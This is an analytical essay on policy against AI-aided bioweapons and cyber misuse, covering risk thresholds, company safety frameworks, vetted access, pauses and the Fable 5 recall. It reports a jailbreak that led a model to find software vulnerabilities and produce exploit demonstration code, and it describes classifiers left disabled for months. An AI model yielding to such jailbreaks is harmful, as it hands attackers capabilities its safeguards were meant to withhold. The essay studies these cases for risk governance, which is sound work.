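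RAND recommends several kinds of measure because different attackers have different weaknesses. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) says RAND's plan considers six types of attacker, from a poorly equipped individual to a state whose science is nearly as advanced as America's. Groups driven by ideology are fairly easy to disrupt but hard to deter. States are hard to disrupt because they can make their own materials and train their own models, but they are fairly easy to deter because they have territory and governments to lose. Guerra told RAND that model safeguards might stop a lone actor but "won't slow down a sophisticated state with a bioweapons program".

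This is why the plan treats the response to an outbreak as a way of preventing one. If doctors can contain a disease quickly and investigators can trace it to its source, a government has less to gain from releasing it and more reason to fear retaliation. A rapid response therefore reduces both the number of attempts by states, *A*, and the damage, *D*, in the earlier formula. It doesn't deter attackers who don't care about the consequences, so in their case it reduces only *D*.

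A single average for all attackers can hide these differences. Suppose lone attackers make 100 attempts a year, enforcement misses 5% of them, and 1% of the missed ones succeed. Well-funded groups make one attempt every two years, enforcement misses 80% of those, and 10% of the missed ones succeed. The lone attackers contribute 0.05 to λ and the groups contribute 0.04, although the groups make only about one in 200 of all attempts.

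The average miss rate here is 5.4%, close to the rate for lone attackers. Halving the miss rate for lone attackers would cut the total λ from 0.09 to 0.065. Halving the number of attempts by groups would cut it almost as much, to 0.07, and doing both would halve it. Multiplying the average miss rate by the average chance of success for all attempts would put λ at 0.056 instead of 0.09, because the attackers who are hardest to stop are also the most likely to succeed.

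### Pooling warning signs

RAND's two detection measures could make the other controls work better together. Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* gives the example of an attacker who tries several AI models, contacts several DNA suppliers and buys materials from separate vendors. Each company sees something ambiguous, and only someone who sees all of it can recognise the pattern.

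Sharing flags can greatly reduce the number of innocent people investigated. Suppose a million people buy from an AI company, a DNA supplier and an equipment seller, and ten of them are planning an attack. Each company independently flags half of the attackers and 1% of everyone else. The AI company alone would flag five attackers and about 10,000 innocent people. If the companies shared their flags and investigated only people flagged by at least two companies, they would still find five attackers on average, but only about 300 innocent people.

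That calculation assumes that an innocent person who looks odd to one company is no more likely to look odd to another. This would often be false for real scientists. A virologist working on a single vaccine project may ask a model about a dangerous virus, order some of its DNA and buy the equipment to study it. If one customer in 1,000 did this, the companies would flag about 1,000 more innocent people. Common causes can therefore produce shared false alarms as well as shared misses. Checking customers' institutions could clear many of these people, so the plan's vetted access would make the shared warnings more useful.

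Sharing requires a common system that no company or country can build by itself, and RAND says several of its measures would be ineffective if the United States acted alone. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) points out that much biological data is freely available because scientists use it to find cures, so restricting access could slow research. Guerra proposes keeping most data open and letting only scientists with verified identities use the datasets most useful for making a weapon.

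She told Axios that AI has not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology, which leaves some time to prepare. But the hardest of the nine measures take more than four years to build, according to ScholarPeer. A government that started when the plan came out would not finish them until after August 2030, more than a year and a half after the experts' forecast period ends.

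## Deciding how much risk is tolerable

While governments build these defences, they and AI companies have to decide how much risk to accept. They can compare possible standards using Righetti's scenario, in which an AI system that can coach attackers adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year and raises the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to about 1%. If enforcement removes 90% of both increases, it prevents an average of 10,800 deaths a year and leaves 1,200. The added chance of an epidemic falls to about 0.085% a year, or one in 1,200.

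### Comparing expected harm with benefits

The simplest standard compares average harm with average benefit. Righetti puts the cost of 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion, or a little over $8 million each. Valued this way, enforcement prevents an average of about $90 billion in harm a year and leaves about $10 billion. By this standard, releasing the model is justified if its benefits exceed that $10 billion plus the cost of enforcement.

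The same method shows when to stop adding safeguards. Removing 95% of the risk instead of 90% would prevent another 600 deaths, a benefit valued at about $5 billion. The extra safeguards are worthwhile if they cost less than that, including the cost of refusing legitimate scientists.

The answer depends on which estimate of harm is used. The 12,000 figure comes from medians, and averages would put the added harm at about 50,000 deaths a year. The enforcement would then leave 5,000 deaths a year instead of 1,200. A model whose medical uses saved 2,000 lives a year would pass the test if harm were estimated from medians but fail it if averages were used.

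An average also doesn't show how the deaths would be spread over time. Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year, a thousand times the 1,200, and most countries tolerate this. But road deaths happen a few at a time, and the yearly total changes slowly. A once-in-1,200-years epidemic would kill nobody in most centuries and then perhaps millions of people at once, most of whom had nothing to do with the model. It could also overwhelm hospitals and governments. Anyone who thinks one such disaster is worse than the same number of separate deaths has to give it extra weight, because the two are equal in expected harm.

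### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

Hazardous industries often set a maximum probability as well. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives two examples. In aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between those levels, the operator must reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable.

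The risk in Righetti's scenario looks small by the nuclear standard. In a population of eight billion, 1,200 deaths a year is an annual risk of about one in 6.7 million per person. Even without enforcement, the risk would be only slightly above the level that British regulators regard as broadly acceptable.

But that limit protects individuals who live near a plant, and Britain judges accidents that kill many people at once by a separate standard. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the country's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) proposed that an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated chance exceeds one in 5,000 a year. The epidemic in Righetti's scenario would be about four times as likely as this limit allows and would kill far more than 50 people. Enforcement would have to remove almost 98% of the added risk to meet the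 limit.

| Risk added by the AI system | No enforcement | Enforcement removes 90% | Comparable limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths a year | 12,000 | 1,200 | None; depends on the benefits |
| Yearly chance of death for each person | 1 in 670,000 | 1 in 6.7 million | British nuclear industry: broadly acceptable below 1 in 1 million |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 1 in 120 | 1 in 1,200 | HSE: intolerable above 1 in 5,000 for 50 or more deaths |

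A limit for AI would also have to specify whether it applies to each model, each company or the whole industry. If ten developers each added a risk of one in 5,000, their combined risk would be about one in 500. Aviation regulators dealt with the same problem when they set their limit. Serious accidents had been happening about once per million flight-hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them, or about one per ten million flight-hours. The regulators assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible faults that could cause a crash, so they set the limit for each at one per billion flight-hours.

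Nobody can check a limit that low by flying aircraft and waiting for failures, because the rule of three would require three billion flight-hours without one. Manufacturers instead measure how often individual parts fail and calculate how often a dangerous combination of failures should occur. If three independent systems each fail once in 1,000 hours, all three should fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Regulators review the calculations, and investigators look for errors in them after every serious accident.

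These methods still fail when an assumption is wrong. On Boeing's 737 MAX, one faulty sensor could make the software push the aircraft's nose down, and pilots did not respond as Boeing had assumed. Two crashes killed 346 people. Nuclear engineers do similar calculations and commonly aim for less than one case of serious core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation. The actual rate has been about one per 4,000 years, counting five meltdowns (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three reactors at Fukushima) in roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide. Fukushima was a common-cause failure, in which one tsunami knocked out the backup power for several reactors at once.

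### Why misuse is harder to measure

Past failure rates are a poor guide to misuse because an attacker, unlike a faulty sensor, looks for the one fault that engineers forgot to test.

There have also been too few attacks to check an estimate against. Righetti cites a 2005 survey in which experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%. Righetti also notes that Matthew Bunn and the political scientist John Mueller used similar models of nuclear terrorism but reached very different conclusions. Some risk analysts therefore want estimates of terrorism risk to combine numbers with qualitative judgement.

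A numerical limit is hard to apply when the risk is this uncertain. Righetti's 90% range for the yearly chance of an epidemic with the AI system is 0.15% to 13%. If enforcement removed 90% of the risk, the range would be about one in 6,700 to one in 77. The British limit of one in 5,000 falls inside that range, so nobody could say with confidence whether the enforcement met it.

Nuclear regulators avoid this problem when they deal with sabotage. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission specifies the kind of attackers that a plant must be able to defeat, rather than a maximum probability of a successful attack, and checks the plant's defences with mock attacks at least every three years. An AI regulator could require that a red team with a stated level of skill, budget and time fails to get dangerous help from a model. It could test this without knowing how many attackers exist, though it would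 still have to decide how capable the red team should be.

OpenAI wants to move towards the safety methods used in aviation and nuclear power. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue the most advanced training runs. The paper calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors would be hard, because models develop new and complex behaviour as they become more capable.

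### Precaution when the probability is unknown

Some scholars argue that when the worst outcome is bad enough, society should act without a reliable probability.

The economist Martin Weitzman gave a mathematical argument for this in a 2009 paper on climate change. Someone with little data can't rule out extreme outcomes, so the probability they assign to an outcome falls only slowly as the outcome gets worse. Statisticians call this a fat tail. The value of protection rises as the outcome gets worse, because each remaining unit of wealth matters more to a society that has lost almost everything. If the value rises faster than the probability falls, the expected value of protection has no upper limit. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem.

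A fat tail matters even to someone who counts only deaths. If each tenfold increase in the death toll makes an attack only five times less likely, attacks that kill ten million people contribute twice as many expected deaths as attacks that kill one million. If the possible tolls also run in tenfold steps from 10,000 to one billion, an estimate that left out attacks killing more than ten million would miss about three-quarters of the expected deaths.

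Weitzman didn't think that society should spend an infinite amount on prevention. Calculating a finite amount requires a limit on how bad the worst outcome can be, and the result depends heavily on that limit. The economist William Nordhaus objected that Weitzman's theorem holds only under special assumptions about the probabilities and about how strongly people dislike risk. The same reasoning could also apply to asteroids, natural pandemics and many other dangers, but no society can spend all its money on each of them.

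Guesses about very unlikely outcomes can also dominate the result. A one-in-a-million chance each year that misuse kills everyone adds 8,000 expected deaths, far more than the 1,200 that enforcement leaves in Righetti's scenario. A chance of one in 100 million adds only 80. Nobody has evidence to show which guess is more accurate, yet the choice between them could determine whether the model passes.

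In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticises the strong form of the precautionary principle, which would forbid anything that might cause serious harm. Restrictions can cause serious harm too. For example, banning a model that helps to develop vaccines might lead to more deaths in the next pandemic. The strong principle would therefore forbid both releasing the model and banning it.

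Sunstein supports special measures against catastrophes, even those whose likelihood regulators can't estimate, as long as regulators consider the measures' costs and the new risks they create. In Righetti's scenario, a regulator could plan for a yearly chance nearer 13% than 1% if the extra protection were fairly cheap. This answers the objection about the costs of restriction, but it doesn't settle how much extra protection is justified. A regulator could claim to follow Sunstein's principle whether it was willing to pay two times the expected benefit or a hundred times.

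*The Precautionary Principle* (2014), by Nassim Taleb and co-authors, defends a stricter rule for risks of ruin, meaning damage that society can't recover from. A gambler who goes bankrupt can't play the next round, so a good average return per round doesn't protect someone who keeps playing. Similarly, a 0.1% yearly chance of ruin becomes a 63% chance over 1,000 years and approaches certainty over longer periods. The paper concludes that benefits can't justify such a risk, and that whoever wants to take it must first show that it is safe. The rule applies only to harm that can spread across the whole world, and leaves local dangers to ordinary risk management.

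A contagious disease can spread across the world, but Righetti bases his estimates on natural pandemics that kill millions, which civilisation would survive. The ruin argument applies much better to a pathogen designed to be worse than anything in nature.

Taleb and his co-authors also applied their rule to genetically modified crops, which most scientific bodies regard as no riskier than conventional ones. Critics see this as a sign that the rule would forbid too much. The rule can also raise the total risk of ruin by forbidding something that reduces other such risks. Suppose natural and laboratory-made diseases carry a 0.2% yearly chance of ruin. A model that halves this through better vaccines but adds 0.05 percentage points through misuse lowers the total to 0.15%.

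The certainty of eventual ruin also depends on the yearly risk staying the same. If it starts at 1% and halves every decade, the chance that ruin ever happens is about 18%. Most people would still find that far too high, but it means the decision depends partly on how fast society improves its defences.

### What companies and laws require

The main written standards specify how severe an event or how capable a model must be, but not what probability of catastrophe is tolerable.

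OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The company's standard is to "sufficiently minimize" such risks, according to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). Righetti concludes that an AI coach would meet the definition because it adds about $100 billion of expected damage a year. But that figure is a yearly average, and the definition concerns the size of a single harm. Every epidemic in his scenario kills more than 10,000 people, so it already counts as severe, even at today's chance of 0.15% a year.

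In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was replacing its safety framework because it no longer suited the systems the company was building. In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, the test was still whether the combined protections were "sufficient" for a model's capabilities and access.

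OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for legal compliance, uses a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. These figures come from California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which also counts serious injuries towards the 50. OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. It promises not to deploy a model if the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels", but it doesn't say what probability is acceptable.

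New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, prohibited the release of a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of killing or seriously injuring at least 100 people or doing at least $1 billion in damage. The governor signed it that December after agreeing to changes that brought it closer to California's law. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers who sign it to set their own criteria for acceptable risk, with a safety margin, and to explain them. Two developers could therefore comply with the code while accepting very different risks.

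| Standard | Harm or capability it covers | Limit on likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| California's act | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | No number |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | No "unreasonable risk" |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | "Sufficiently minimize" |
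| EU code of practice | Capability tiers set by the developer | Set by the developer |
| Anthropic's policy | Capability thresholds | No number |

Researchers' definitions differ even more. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, gives several million deaths as an example of a catastrophe. A company could, without inconsistency, report a very low risk of a catastrophe on that scale and a much higher risk of one as California law defines it.

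Anthropic used to promise safeguards that would keep risks "below acceptable levels" (*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, 2025). It rewrote the policy in February 2026 and says it now publishes reports that "quantify risk" across its deployed models (Anthropic, 2026). But the headings on misalignment in its *Risk Report* (2026), published that August, rate likelihood in words such as "low" and "very unlikely". Readers can understand such words very differently. In 1951 US intelligence analysts described a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". When one of them, Sherman Kent, asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

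Anthropic's policy uses capability thresholds for weapons. In May 2026 the company revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons so that it more closely matched the threat the company was worried about. *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), a Russian article on the August report, describes the new threshold as looser. The old one covered models that significantly help attackers, and the new one covers models that functionally replace scarce human expertise. A model that crosses the old threshold could fall short of the new one, even though the risk it poses is the same.

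*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) criticises capability thresholds because they leave out circumstances outside the model, such as how many people want to attack. If ten times as many people tried, the risk would rise but the model would stay in the same tier. Capability is much easier to measure than the number of attackers, which helps to explain why companies prefer capability thresholds.

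A late-2026 proposal from OpenAI keeps this approach. Its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, want developers to prove that their safeguards are adequate before a model crosses a set capability limit, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They would set the limits partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories. Perplexity also doesn't measure how likely an attack is, and the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits.

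Any standard also needs someone to check that the safeguards are working. According to *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия*, an internal setting disabled both blocking and logging by Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers for 11 months on the platforms where it collects human feedback. About 50,000 vetted contractors had 133 million conversations there. The company's February risk report had not considered these platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic later searched the conversations and found no clear malicious use. The failure supports outside inspection, because a company can appear to meet its standard while a safeguard is off.

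### Choosing the baseline

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that developers increasingly measure the risk their models add, but don't agree on what to compare it with. For novices, OpenAI compares its model with the tools available in 2021. It may also consider rival models. Fortune (2025) reported that, under rules OpenAI updated in April 2025, the company would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one.

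If each company counts only the risk its model adds to that from rival models, a large risk can go uncounted. Suppose three companies offer equally capable models with equally good safeguards. An attacker needs only one of them, so expected deaths are 2,000 a year without any of the models and 14,000 with one, two or all three. Each company can truthfully report that its own model adds no expected deaths, although together the three models add 12,000 a year.

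In this example, the comparison with rivals shows that one company would achieve nothing by withdrawing its model alone. But a government can make rules for all three companies, so it should compare the world with these models to a world without any of them. InfoCom reports that Altman and Brockman argue common standards would let companies keep developing better models without putting more careful companies at a disadvantage.

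A baseline that moves with each release can also hide growing risk. If each model is 10% riskier than the last, no single release looks alarming, but the risk is 2.6 times as high after ten releases. OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline prevents this. Anthropic has tried to limit the influence of competitors differently. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, it has committed to keeping certain protections, including classifiers and access controls, on models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do.

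The strictest rule would allow no added risk. In Righetti's scenario, enforcement that removes 90% of the increase would break this rule, because 1,200 of the added deaths would remain. The model could still satisfy the rule if it prevented at least as many deaths from other biological attacks, for instance by helping doctors detect outbreaks sooner. Lone attackers were expected to cause 2,000 deaths a year before the model's release, so the model would have to prevent 60% of those. A regulator would need good evidence for such a claim, because a company has an interest in exaggerating its model's benefits.

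A government could also set a limit on the total risk, whatever its source. But today's annual chance of an epidemic is 0.15%, or about one in 670, which already exceeds the British limit of one in 5,000. Even perfect enforcement against AI misuse would leave that risk in place. Meeting such a limit would require better protections, such as wider DNA screening and faster vaccines, against attackers who don't use AI.

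## Choosing a policy when enforcement falls short

A company or government whose enforcement misses too many attempts can accept the risk, ban the model, or try to reduce the number of attempts (*A*), the miss rate (*m*), the share of missed attempts that succeed (*s*) or the damage from each success (*D*). Measures to reduce these range in severity from making some scientists fill in an application to making everyone on Earth wear a camera.

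### Restricting who gets the full model

Anthropic offers the same underlying model under two names. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, which passes many requests about biology and hacking to a weaker model. Mythos 5.1 has fewer of these restrictions, and only vetted people and organisations can use it. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, published in September 2026, describes one access programme for people who defend computer systems and another for life scientists. A vetted biologist gets looser biology safeguards, but all other safeguards stay on. At first only US organisations could use Mythos 5.1. The company now invites both computer defenders and life scientists to apply for a newer version, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

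OpenAI similarly gives unrestricted access to its cyber models only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). It was stricter with GPT-6 Astra, the first model whose cyber capabilities it rated Critical, the top level of its safety framework. Axios reported in September that OpenAI would let only a small group of testers use Astra's full cyber capabilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

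Vetting mainly lowers *s*, because an attacker outside the programme must use a weaker model. Righetti's scenario gives a rough idea of the effect. If only 100,000 biologists with PhDs could use the AI coach, and everyone else got no useful help, those biologists would make about 0.03 attempts a year at his rates, or one every 33 years. The AI would then add about 0.08 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic, compared with about 0.85 if everyone could use it.

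The remaining risk comes from insiders and impostors. Bruce Ivins was a biodefence researcher and would have passed almost any check of his employer and qualifications. If one in 20 attackers outside the programme got in with a stolen or false identity, the added risk would rise from 0.08 to about 0.12 percentage points. Monitoring therefore has to continue after the company admits someone.

Vetting can also shut out honest users. A biologist at a small institute may have no one to vouch for them, or may live in a country the company doesn't serve. Vetting suits virology fairly well because few people need the most dangerous help, and most of them work for institutions that a company can check. It suits cyber security less well because almost every organisation that writes software has to look for faults in it.

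### Withholding a capability

A company that can't yet tell good users from bad ones can withhold a dangerous capability from all of them. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked almost all questions about biology because its tests had shown that the model could give an attacker help they couldn't find anywhere else (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). The alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months, which would also have kept it from programmers and other users who never ask about biology.

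Harmful requests are difficult to tell apart from legitimate ones because legitimate work can look dangerous. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, they isolated parts of a snake venom that makes blood pressure crash. Anthropic therefore drew its first boundary very wide, so that someone who got slightly past the classifier would reach only harmless biology.

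When the classifier blocked a question, a less capable model answered instead. In August Anthropic retrained the classifier and reduced these switches by about 85%, mostly for everyday questions about health and education. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, so professional biologists still couldn't use Fable 5 for their research.

Blocking molecular design can hold back treatments for the diseases that an attacker might use. Anthropic had outside laboratories test proteins that Mythos 5.1 had designed to attach to particular targets in the body or on a virus. Designing such a protein is often the first step towards a drug. Nearly half of the designs worked, compared with a typical 10% to 15%. One target was a protein from Nipah virus, a deadly pathogen.

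A classifier blocks access to a capability but leaves it in the model, so a universal jailbreak or theft of the model could make it available again. Removing the knowledge from the model is harder to undo, but vetted scientists then lose it too, unless the company trains a second model for them. Withholding a capability makes most sense when an attacker would need only one or two answers, because account reviews and bans would come too late, while a broad block can stop the attacker at the first question.

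### Pausing

In a pause, a company either delays releasing a finished model or stops developing a new one. Either kind keeps *s* from rising for a while but does nothing about the models people can already use. Its value depends largely on what happens during the pause.

Anthropic's release of its first Mythos model is a good example of a useful delay. In April 2026, the company released the model only to selected government and technology partners, so that organisations responsible for critical infrastructure could find and repair their vulnerabilities. It released a public version with safeguards two months later.

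Suppose a new model would add 0.01 to λ, the expected number of catastrophes a year. If its developer waits six months and no rival releases an equivalent, the delay avoids 0.005 expected catastrophes. If a rival releases an equivalent after two months, the delay avoids only about 0.0017. But if governments use the six months to finish a defence that halves the added risk, the defence avoids another 0.005 in every later year. In biology, that defence might be wider screening of DNA orders, which takes much longer to set up than a software fix.

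In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The argument for the change is that if one company pauses alone, attackers can switch to a rival's model, so the pause may protect nobody. The company would also lose influence, and the least careful developers would set the pace of development for everyone.

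The case against it is that the promise now lapses when competition is fiercest, which is also when companies are most tempted to cut corners. If three developers are equally advanced, each can cite the other two as a reason to continue, and none of them pauses. A public commitment to stop can also pressure rivals and alert governments to a problem.

A company that paused alone could still reduce the risk if it had no lead and its safeguards were weaker than its rivals', because attackers would then have to use better-defended models. The new policy is hard to defend in that case. This problem matters less for biology, where Anthropic has promised to keep certain protections regardless of what its competitors do.

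A joint pause avoids most of the problem. Each company could promise to stop if the others did, with outside inspectors checking compliance, or a government could order them all to stop. A joint pause would do far more harm than a delay at one company, because everyone would wait longer for new medicines and other benefits. It is worth considering when λ is high and no single company's safeguards can lower it.

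### Recalling a model: Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to either model, wherever they were and even if they worked for the company. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

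The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a jailbreak for Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and, in one case, produced code showing how to exploit the flaw. Neither side's public account suggests that the finding would have helped anyone make a biological weapon or cause mass deaths.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, Anthropic accepts that some jailbreaks will get through. It aims to keep them either narrow or very hard to find, and to catch the people who use them through monitoring. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 in thousands of hours of testing. Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying such a rule to every developer would "essentially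 halt all new model deployments".

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick raised a different concern in a letter to Anthropic, that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that one of the rules he relied on applies when there is an "unacceptable risk" of diversion to military intelligence. Like most of the legal standards for catastrophic harm, this one sets no numerical threshold.

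Officials also objected to how Anthropic had responded. An unnamed official accused it of "recklessness" in FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, and another source said it had dismissed the government's first warnings. A source close to the company denied this, saying that officials gave no details in their first call and only asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes.

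The two standards can lead to different conclusions about the same jailbreak. Anthropic asked how much the jailbreak added to what attackers could already do, while the government asked whether a hostile state might benefit from it. A state has experts who can do much more with partial help than a beginner can. But concern about a few intelligence services is a weak reason to cut off every foreigner. Mayer Brown says nobody had used those grounds for such a broad restriction before.

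### Whether one jailbreak justified the recall

The two sides also disagreed about what the jailbreak could do. FOX Business reported the officials' claim that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the full cyber abilities of Mythos. Anthropic said the method exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart. In its tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every other model it tried could produce the same demonstration.

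Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic had asked to review Amazon's report, largely agreed with the company. In her view, the behaviour was more valuable to defenders than to attackers, and any attempt to block it would weaken the model for defence (Kahn, 2026, *‘Fix this code’*). About 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the order, which described models of this class as "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting faults, SC Media reported. Many signatories use such tools in their work, so they had an interest in getting Fable 5 back. Still, Anthropic's tests are more specific than anything officials said publicly in support of the broader claim.

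If the jailbreak was as narrow as Anthropic said, it was very weak evidence of an unacceptable miss rate, because testers find narrow jailbreaks in good systems as well as bad ones. Suppose officials initially thought there was a 20% chance that Fable 5's safeguards were inadequate, and that someone was certain to find a narrow jailbreak if they were inadequate and 95% likely to find one if they were sound. The discovery should then have raised their estimate only to about 21%.

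A universal jailbreak would have been much stronger evidence that the safeguards were inadequate. If the chance of finding one within three days was 40% with inadequate safeguards and 5% with sound ones, finding one should have raised the same 20% suspicion of inadequacy to 67%. The officials' complaint about Anthropic's attitude would also matter if accurate, because a company that ignores warnings leaves attackers more time to use a jailbreak.

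Anthropic has since proposed a common scale for judging jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. It has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do;
- how many different harmful tasks it works for;
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack;
- how easily other people can find it.

Amazon's discovery would score low on the first if Anthropic's tests are right, although it was apparently easy to use. A scale that added the scores could therefore rate it as fairly serious. Multiplying them would be closer to the actual risk, because a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new is harmless however easy it is to use.

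The government relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June Lutnick let certain organisations use Mythos 5 again after deciding that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but interrupted harmless programming work more often.

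It isn't clear that officials lifted the restrictions because of the classifier. FOX Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* notes that nobody had explained which changes or assurances led to the decision. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on rules for future models. The Commerce Department kept the right to restore the controls.

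By September, Anthropic was letting every user of Fable 5.1 search for software vulnerabilities, though not write code to exploit them. Much of what the jailbreak had unlocked was now an ordinary feature. This supports the view that the original finding was minor, but Anthropic made that judgement about its own product.

A recall lowers *s* for anyone who relied on the model and can't find an equally good one elsewhere. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, about 5% of a year. Withdrawing a model that added 0.01 to λ for that long would avoid about 0.0005 expected catastrophes, and fewer if attackers switched to another model. Everyone else would lose the model too, including people who use it to repair vulnerabilities. A recall is worth that loss if someone publishes a universal jailbreak that gives attackers a new capability and the developer can't fix it before attackers can use it.

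Governments that want this power also need a clear legal basis for it. According to Mayer Brown, the Commerce Department had consistently held that letting foreigners use software remotely was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to bring such access under export control. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Companies also need to know the standard in advance, because they can't build safeguards to meet one they learn about only after a recall. Anthropic supports a power to block unsafe models, provided a law sets out a fair and transparent process. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, expresses scepticism about government intervention in releases but calls for any such process to at least be predictable.

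### Watching everyone

All of these measures depend on attackers using a model that someone controls. Bostrom's proposal for a world where mass destruction has become easy would work without that control, because it involves monitoring people instead of models.

He calls it the "High-tech Panopticon", after an 18th-century design for a prison in which one guard could watch every inmate. Everyone would wear cameras and microphones in a device around the neck. Software would interpret the recordings as they arrived and pass anything suspicious to an officer, who could speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send a drone or the police. In the formula, this would lower *m* for every attacker, including one who used an open-weight model at home.

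Bostrom calculates that if the system cost about $140 per person a year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1% of global output, or about $1.1 trillion a year for eight billion people. He thinks the system might save money by preventing ordinary crime.

The expected harm in Righetti's scenario is too small to justify this surveillance. Righetti values the deaths that an AI coach would add at about $100 billion a year, so the surveillance would cost about 11 times as much as the harm it could prevent, even if it worked perfectly. Using averages instead of medians raises the harm to about $400 billion, which is still less than half the cost. Neither comparison counts the loss of privacy. The proposal makes sense only for much larger risks, such as Bostrom's scenario in which a few thousand people could each destroy a city.

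Bostrom acknowledges serious objections. A dictator could use the system to prevent rebellion, and an intolerant majority could use it to punish people who live or think differently. People who know that everything they say is recorded may stop saying anything controversial. The system would also have to operate in every country if a single attacker anywhere could kill billions, so states that valued privacy would be pressured to give it up. If abuse of the system carried a 0.1% yearly chance of lasting tyranny, the chance over 50 years would be about 5%.

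He also describes an even harsher measure, imprisoning people before they act. He expects that after a few great cities were destroyed, many people would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. He roughly estimates that there are 8,000 plotters who can't be deterred, so this would mean imprisoning 800,000 innocent people.

Bostrom argues against waiting until the danger is obvious, because the system would take years to build, while a discovery that made mass destruction easy might leave only days or hours to react. One possibility is to build it early and leave it mostly switched off. He concedes that this risks "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later government could switch it on. Requiring several independent bodies to approve each use would reduce the danger, but he leaves open how well this would work. He also suggests that a system built carefully in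 calm times might prevent a worse one built in a panic. He doesn't say whether the benefits outweigh the dangers.

Fear of abuse also arises in practice. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance, and Reuters reports that the government retaliated by putting the company on a national security blacklist.

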